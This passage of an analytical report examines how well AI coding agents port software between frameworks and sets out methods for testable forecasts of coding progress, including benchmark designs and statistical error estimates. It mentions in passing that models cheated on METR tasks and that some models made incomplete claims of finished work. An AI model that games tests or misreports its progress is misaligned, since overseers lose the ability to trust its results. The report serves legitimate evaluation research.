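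Many of the failures on large projects happened simply because the agent stopped early. Codex wrote 1,059 lines to replace Hugo, a website generator of 122,000 lines. For a task manager with more than 52 commands, agents typically wrote 10 to 12. Runs could last four hours but averaged between 16 and 39 minutes, depending on the agent. The same models would have produced a good deal more if a person had checked the result and told them that 40 commands were left.

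A single mistake could also make an otherwise good translation fail most of its tests. In one agent's port of a tool that counts lines of code, the count was off by one and 96% of the tests failed. On another project, a syntax error kept the program from loading, and it passed 0.5% of its tests. A different model in the same harness avoided the error and passed 99.5%. A team therefore can't judge from an average pass rate how much repair work remains, since the program that passed 0.5% may have needed one corrected line.

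The harness affected the scores here too. GPT-5.2 passed 30.4% of the tests in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and 43.0% in the open-source harness OpenCode.

### What companies report

The company reports describe much larger jobs than the Conduit task, and people usually took part in the work. The table compares three ports of web applications: Strawberry's, Kiráľ's trials for Kontent.ai, and the Conduit task.

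| | Strawberry | Kontent.ai | Conduit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | React to Svelte | A sample application to five other frameworks | Vue to React |
| Size | 130,000 lines | Small | 2,261 lines |
| Time | Two weeks | Under ten minutes per component | Up to 11 hours |
| Part played by people | Engineers wrote rules for good Svelte in advance and worked alongside the agents | Kiráľ wrote the prompt and left the agent to work | None after the prompt |
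| Checks | The old code, kept alongside the new | Reference screenshots and tests | 21,769 hidden checks and six agents |
| Did models know the target? | Yes, though older Svelte was more familiar | Yes | Yes, very well |
| What went wrong | Missing features and unreliable drag and drop at launch | Angular and React Native versions often didn't build | Mostly small differences in behaviour |

Kiráľ's trials are the only company ports that resemble the controlled tests, and their results are similar. The Angular port failed even though every model was trained on plenty of Angular code, so familiarity with the target framework wasn't enough.

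Two other companies moved towards React. Siro ported to Next.js, and Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, switched from Solid to React. Both moves fit Kinlan's view that React attracts projects, but they also show that agents make it easier to leave a framework.

The largest example is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the language Zig to Rust. It covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days. Reading that much code at 500 lines an hour would take 1,071 hours, or 11 working days for a dozen people doing nothing else. Whoever approves a port of that size at that speed has to rely mostly on tests. Unlike a typical React application, Bun has tests well suited to this. Most are JavaScript and TypeScript programs that Bun runs, so they work the same way whether Bun itself is written in Zig or Rust.

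Bun's target, Rust, was also easier than a new framework would be, since models have been trained on far more Rust than Zig. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, bought Bun in December 2025, so it has a commercial interest in good news about what agents can do.

### Why the two kinds of evidence seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a success. Strawberry launched its Svelte version with a few features missing and drag and drop still unreliable. Under the rules of SWE Refactor Bench, either fault would mean a score of zero if even one check covered it. Strawberry's engineers knew about the problems and decided the new version was worth having anyway. If Hong and colleagues had accepted ports that passed 99% of the checks, the success rate for the same code would have been 38% instead of 5%.

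Each standard suits some projects. A software library with thousands of unknown users needs something close to the strict one. A company porting its own front end can use the looser one, because it can see which features its customers use and repair the rest after launch.

Help from people is probably the next most important difference. Agents' most common faults on RepoMod-Bench's large projects are stopping early and leaving one fatal bug. Both are easy for a person to notice and for an agent to fix once told. Nobody has measured how much this help improves results. Researchers could repeat some of these ports with an engineer allowed to spend, say, two hours on each, and count how many more succeed.

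Published accounts surely overstate how often ports succeed, because teams that abandon a port have little reason to tell anyone, particularly if they sell developer tools. Suppose 100 companies try to port an application and 20 succeed. If half of those 20 write about it but only one in 20 of the companies that failed does, readers will find ten accounts of success and four of failure, a success rate of 71% when the real one is 20%. These numbers are invented, and the real bias could be smaller or larger.

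The company reports can show that something is possible, but not how often it works. Strawberry's port shows that agents can help move a real application away from React, though another company couldn't use it to predict whether its own port would take two weeks or fail.

Spring, Quarkus, React, Svelte and Rust were all in the models' training data. None of these ports, in tests or in companies, required a model to learn the target framework from its documentation, so they don't show whether an agent could. The results suggest that preserving behaviour is the difficult part even when the target is familiar, and an unfamiliar target would presumably make porting harder.

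### Whether newer models do better on the same test

For a forecast, the change in scores between models matters more than the scores themselves, and there is little evidence about that change. The papers on ScarfBench, SWE Refactor Bench and RepoMod-Bench each tested roughly one generation of models. Comparing scores across the papers doesn't measure progress, because the projects, time limits and tests were all different. For example, Opus 4.5 passed 48% of the checks in RepoMod-Bench on average, and Opus 5 passed about 93% in SWE Refactor Bench, but we can't tell how much of that difference is due to the model.

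Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) gives successive models the same task. Every makes Proof, an online document editor that kept crashing after its launch. Several parts of the program, including the database, some repair routines and the live editing session, could each overwrite a document. The task is to redesign this part of Proof so that only one of them controls a document's contents, and to remove the rest. Although this is a redesign rather than a port, the agent likewise has to replace the structure of a working system and keep what users rely on.

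Two human engineers did the same job and scored 89 and 96 out of 100. The models did as follows:

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler system (of 25) | 2 | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| No leftover old paths or stubs (of 17) | 2 | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| Evidence of correctness (of 25) | 10 | 7 | 14 | 24 |
| Total, all six categories (of 100) | 33.5 | 62.5 | 63 | 91 |

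Opus 4.7 left nearly all the old machinery in place, while Fable 5 removed most of it and scored between the two engineers. If the result is representative, models went from clearly inadequate to roughly human level at this kind of work within a few releases.

The table is limited evidence because it has one selected run per model, all on one codebase. The testers gave each model different follow-up instructions and pushed some to continue after incomplete claims. Fable 5 also ran at a higher effort setting than the others. GPT-5.5 followed a plan that Opus 4.7 had written, yet scored 16.5 out of 20 for the quality of its plan, compared with 12.5 for Opus 4.7. Two graders gave the same Opus 4.7 run 29 and 38 points.

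A nine-point gap between graders can't explain a gain of 57.5, though, and follow-up instructions are unlikely to account for all of the rest. The gain is probably real, but its size could be off by a lot. A score based on judging the design also doesn't show that every behaviour survived, so an agent could do very well on Every's test and still fail one check in 21,769.

More reliable comparisons should be possible soon. IBM's *ScarfBench* introduced a public leaderboard for the Java test, where newer agents can attempt the same 204 ports. Scores on SWE Refactor Bench also have plenty of room to rise, since no model has produced an accepted port for 13 of its 20 tasks.

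SWE Refactor Bench can meaningfully compare Opus 5 with a model from 2027 only if the same six agents check both models' ports for differences. Opus 5 powered two of the six agents, and those two found a difference in more than half of the ports they examined. The other four used weaker models and found one in about a quarter. With only those four, the benchmark would have accepted 46 ports instead of 28. Switching the agents to better models as they come out would therefore lower scores and could hide real progress in porting.

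## How to test a forecast of coding ability one or two years ahead

"Coding models won't improve much" can survive almost any result, because whoever said it can decide afterwards how much is much. A version that could fail might read:

> The 50% time horizon of the best publicly released coding model will grow less than fivefold between 31 December 2026 and 31 December 2028. METR will measure the best model at each date on the same tasks, with the same token and time limits, and will count cheating as failure.

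These details make up the forecast's resolution criterion, the rule set in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. They include a rule on cheating because METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated cheating. Without that rule, both sides could have cited the model as evidence that they were right.

It also matters that the forecast counts only publicly released models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If unreleased models counted, the forecast could fail long before any customer had a better model to use, and few people could check the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's access to Anthropic depends on the company's own policies.

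METR may also never publish the number being forecast. It warns that its chart isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and in September 2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A missing measurement can look like a plateau on a chart, so the forecast should treat it as no result.

Tests can also become too easy to measure further progress. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite that are estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and in February 2026 Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Replacing such tasks is expensive. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* urges METR to add tasks that take 16 hours to five days. One commenter expects the difficulty of building and timing tasks to grow exponentially, and the results to become less valid because most jobs that long aren't self-contained.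 The commenter argues that at some point the time horizon in its original form may not be worth maintaining.

A two-year forecast needs a fallback in case METR stops measuring. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical method that puts many tests on one scale, using models that have taken more than one of them. The two sides could agree to apply this method to coding tests alone, provided at least five models have taken both the old and new tests. If the fallback also fails, the forecast is void.

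The example forecast is about growth rather than reaching a certain number of hours, because growth is much less sensitive to errors in the figures for how long tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in those figures. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger contractors did the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

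### How long to wait

Suppose one person expects time horizons to keep doubling every four months, and another expects a near-stall in which they double every 24 months. After a year, the first expects eightfold growth (three doublings) and the second expects 1.4-fold growth (half a doubling), a gap of 2.5 doublings. Whether METR's measurements can show which prediction is closer depends on how large the measurement errors are.

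METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The standard error, which is the typical size of a measurement's error, follows from the interval:

1. The top of the interval is 729/170, or 4.29, times the bottom. That is log₂(4.29) = 2.10 doublings.
2. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so one measurement has a standard error of 2.10/3.92 = 0.54 doublings.
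3. Growth is the difference between two measurements. If their errors are independent, its standard error is 0.54 × √2 = 0.76 doublings.

The table compares this error with the gap between the two predictions. The last column applies if the two people agree on a threshold halfway between their predictions, which is 3.4-fold growth after one year.

| Time between measurements | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 24 months | Gap in doublings | Gap in standard errors | Chance of a wrong verdict |
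|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.1-fold | 0.6 | 0.8 | 34% |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.25 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5% |
| 2 years | 64-fold | 2-fold | 5 | 6.6 | under 0.1% |

A year is long enough to distinguish between these two predictions, but three months is too short. A judgment made after three months would be wrong about a third of the time, so a single disappointing or impressive release can't show whether progress has stalled.

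Other pairs of predictions take longer to separate. METR's trend since 2019 gives 3.6-fold growth a year, barely above the 3.4-fold threshold, so if progress returned to that trend, it would be classified as a stall in the one-year test more than 40% of the time. With a threshold chosen to separate the long-run trend from a near-stall, the chance of confusing the two is 18% after one year and 4% after two. The example forecast therefore runs for two years, with a fivefold threshold that lies between the twofold growth of a near-stall and the 13-fold growth of the long-run trend. Distinguishing a four-month doubling time from an eight-month one takes about as long, with an error rate of 16% after one year and 2% after two.

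All these error rates rise when the tasks become too easy for the models. The interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, implies a standard error of 0.93 doublings. If both measurements were that imprecise, the one-year test in the table would be wrong 17% of the time instead of 5%. Adding long tasks reduces the error. The intervals for Opus 4.5 implied a standard error of 0.90 doublings on METR's older suite, which had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and 0.54 on the suite with 31 such tasks.

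Using the same tasks for both measurements also reduces the error in the estimated growth. If a suite happens to contain many tasks that suit language models, every model's time horizon comes out too high, and part of that error cancels when two results are compared. If r is the correlation between the errors in the two measurements, the standard error of the growth is 0.54 × √(2(1 − r)). This is 0.76 when the errors are uncorrelated and 0.54 when r = 0.5, at which point the one-year test is wrong only 1% of the time. METR publishes its data, so a forecaster could estimate r before choosing a threshold.

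The errors don't cancel if the tasks change. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 138 minutes on its old task suite and 214 minutes on the new one. Comparing GPT-5's old figure with Opus 4.5's new one would show 2.3-fold growth, but the growth on the new suite alone was 1.5-fold.

Using the best model's estimate introduces a smaller bias, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If METR measured three equally good models with independent errors, the top estimate would on average be 37% above the true value. The bias largely cancels if METR picks the best of the same number of models at both dates.

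### Scoring rules

Forecasters who agree on whether a threshold will be met may differ in how sure they are, and the Brier score takes this into account. For one forecast, it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many forecasts, and lower is better. If a stall doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.81, and someone who gave it 60% scores 0.36. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

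The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probability they believe. If someone thinks an event has a 70% chance, saying so gives an expected score of 0.21, while claiming to be certain gives a worse 0.30. Fithian used proper scoring rules to compare different ways of estimating time horizons. A single score means little, though, because an event correctly given a 70% chance will still fail to happen three times in ten.

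A likelihood ratio is more useful when there is only one result. It states how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under another. If measured growth is g doublings with standard error s, and two hypotheses predict m₁ and m₂ doublings, then with normally distributed errors:

LR = exp{[(g − m₂)² − (g − m₁)²] / (2s²)}

If METR finds fourfold growth after a year, then g = 2. With m₁ = 3, m₂ = 0.5 and s = 0.76, the ratio is about 3, meaning that fourfold growth is about three times as probable if horizons double every four months as it is in a near-stall. Someone who had given the near-stall an 80% chance and the four-month trend 20% should now give the near-stall 57%. Eightfold growth would have a ratio of more than 200 and should lower the near-stall's probability from 80% to below 2%. After only three months, even growth that matched the four-month trend exactly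 would have a ratio of 1.4.

### Forecasts that have come due

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecast about AI and code in March 2025, when he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The six months ended in September 2025. Eight months later, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code, and few companies use AI as heavily. Amodei was wrong about the date. He also didn't specify whose code he meant or who would count it.

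How accurate *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, looks depends on the measure used. It predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would reach 85% by the end of August 2025. Aaron Staley, a commenter in the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), pointed out that month that the best score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out. That gain was about half of what the scenario predicted.

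The scenario's steepest curve also reached an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. Another commenter in the thread doubted that any model that year would have eight times GPT-5's time horizon. The doubt was justified, because on METR's 50% estimates even Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had less than five times GPT-5's horizon. But Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, an 80% horizon of four hours, which would make the curve only a few months early.

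The other two assessments are further apart. TheZvi judges that the roughly twofold speed-up METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Naam looks at real tasks inside AI companies and finds that the original scenario overestimated their length by a factor of more than 100. All four assessments could be correct, but without an agreed measure, supporters of the scenario can cite TheZvi's assessment and critics can cite Naam's.

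The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has probably predicted both too much progress and too little. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) explains that he had thought there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. METR's estimate for GPT-5 that month was 2 hours 17 minutes. For 2026, according to TheZvi, he expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is about 2, but its range of roughly 1.3 to 3 starts near the top of Greenblatt's range, so the second error is less certain.

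Sceptics have made dated predictions too. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog predicted that models would stop advancing before 2026 unless someone scaled up an architectural breakthrough. Opus 4.6 came out in the first two months of 2026 with more than twice the time horizon of Opus 4.5. The prediction looks wrong, but the commenter never defined a breakthrough and could say that one had happened. A claim that models can't do "deep thinking" is similarly hard to test until someone lists tasks that require it. The doubt about GPT-5's successors in 2025 was easier to check because it included a multiple and a year, and it proved correct.

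Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 is easier to score because she gave probabilities. She gave a 20% chance that the best time horizon would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. If METR's lower bound of 16 hours for Mythos Preview is right, the first outcome didn't happen, and that part of her forecast earns a good Brier score of 0.04.

METR's old tasks can't show whether the horizon passed Cotra's median of 24 hours. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That would put the horizon above her median, but Todd calculated the figure from Anthropic's capability index rather than measuring it. In March, Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours but doubted that METR could build tasks to check it. METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment and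 colleagues warn in the title of their update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

A forecast can also look better than it is because the test couldn't have contradicted it. On 7 April 2026, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a time horizon of about 16 hours from the model's scores on other tests. In May, METR reported at least 16 hours. METR would have reported the same if the true figure had been 60 hours, so the result is evidence only against much lower predictions.

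Several other forecasts are still open. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 from its recent tenfold a year. Growth before 2024 was about threefold a year, so a reasonable threshold for a slowdown would be 5.5-fold, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. Ord expects a slowdown in 2027 or later. Kokotajlo now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, according to Mother Jones. He could make that forecast testable by naming an index and a rate, such as capability scores rising four times as fast as they did before October 2025.

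### A test based on ports

Time horizons could show that coding models in general had stalled, but not whether agents are getting better at moving React applications to a new framework. To measure that, somebody would have to test agents on the same ports every six months, for instance from January 2027 to January 2029. A research group could afford the following design.

1. **Forty unpublished React applications.** Companies lend them, and they range from 2,000 to 50,000 lines. A public demonstration site such as Conduit won't do. The testers use only model providers that don't keep the data, as METR does for its private tasks.
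2. **A private framework with a full manual.** A public framework released after today's training cutoffs would be in later models' training data before the test ended, so the testers write one and don't publish it. Agents also port every application to Svelte, for comparison.
3. **Hidden behavioural tests.** The testers record them from the React versions, check that deliberately broken versions fail, and have people write a few ports to show that the private framework can pass. An agent's port succeeds if it passes 99% of the checks and a reviewer confirms that it really uses the new framework.
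4. **A budget of $100 and 24 hours per attempt.** OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Without a cap, higher spending could pass for greater ability.
5. **Five attempts at each application.** This makes 200 attempts per agent and framework in each round, at a cost of at most $20,000.

Repeating the same tasks prevents a change in the mix of tasks from looking like progress. In OpenAI's own figures, its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. An equal mix of the two would give an average of 52%. Three monitoring tasks for every coding task would raise it to about 65% without any improvement in the agents.

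With 200 attempts per round on the same 40 applications, the change in the success rate between two rounds has a standard error of at most five percentage points. That standard error doesn't account for how results might differ on other companies' applications, which is a reason to borrow applications from many kinds of business.

If agents start to complete more than 90% of the ports, the test can no longer measure much improvement. The testers should therefore include a second set of larger applications from the first round, even if every agent initially fails them, so that they have a starting score to compare with if the main set becomes too easy.

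### Keeping a model frozen

A better score might come from the model or from the harness. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical gain between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, and complains that METR tested neither. (By September 2026 METR listed both among the harnesses it chooses from.)

The testers can separate the effect of the model from that of the harness by freezing one of each in January 2027 and running every combination of old and new in later rounds. Suppose the frozen pair completes 20% of the ports. Two years later, the frozen model completes 30% in the newest harness, the newest model completes 45% in the frozen harness, and the newest pair completes 65%. Of the 45-point gain, the new harness alone added 10 points, the new model alone added 25, and combining the two added the remaining 10.

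Companies may withdraw a frozen model before the test ends. When METR moved to its new suite, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. The testers should therefore freeze both the best commercial model and an open-weight model, whose files they can keep. Comparing the frozen open-weight model with the best open-weight model of 2029 would give a second estimate of the gain from better models, and would still be possible if the commercial model were withdrawn.

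### What each view predicts

METR's formula for success rates gives rough predictions for the test. In that formula, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds of success on a task by 2^b. With b = 0.6, close to the value for Opus 4.6, the odds rise about 1.5-fold per doubling. If the best agent starts by completing 20% of the ports to the private framework, its success rate would change like this:

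| Doubling time of the horizon | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 20% | 47% | 75% |
| 8 months | 20% | 32% | 47% |
| 24 months | 20% | 24% | 27% |

The testers should recalculate the table after the first round and publish it before the second, because ports may respond differently from METR's tasks and the 20% is an assumption. The top and bottom rows differ by 23 points after one year, which is more than four standard errors, but would differ by about ten points, or two standard errors, after six months.

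People who think the sources of improvement are running out should expect the result in the bottom row if they mean that progress will nearly stall. That forecast fails if the success rate after two years is above 37%, halfway between the bottom and middle rows. Ord's argument implies a slowdown instead, so he would predict that the odds of success rise by a smaller factor in the second year than in the first. Odds are a better measure here than percentage points because the last few points before 100% are much harder to gain. A rise from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds by four, as does a rise from 50% to 80%.

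People who expect improvement to continue at its recent pace should predict a result near the top row. If the best agent completes fewer than 60% of the ports after two years, they will have been wrong about ports, even if the time horizon on METR's tasks has kept doubling every four months.

Success rates alone can't test the third view, because it predicts they will rise. After each round, engineers should also finish one randomly chosen port of each application to a standard its owner would release. The third view predicts that after two years the success rate will be above 37%, but the median hours engineers need to finish a port will have fallen by less than a quarter. The view fails this test if the hours fall by half. Its supporters could fairly reply that ports are unusually favourable to AI because the old application already shows what to build, so the result wouldn't settle the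 question for new products.

Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, on tasks from the organisation's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). None met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee. One round of testing can't show whether models are getting closer to that standard, but repeating it with the same tasks and standard would.

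The comparison with Svelte tests Kinlan's training loop. If agents get much better at porting to Svelte but not to the private framework, a framework's presence in the training data still matters a lot. If both success rates rise and the gap between them closes, the makers of a new framework mostly need a good manual. With 200 attempts with each framework, the test can reliably detect only a gap of ten percentage points or more.

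A flat result could mean that companies had stopped improving their models or that they had stopped releasing the better ones. To find out which, the testers could ask each company to run its best internal model on the same ports under supervision. If a company refused, the testers could report only that its released models had stalled.
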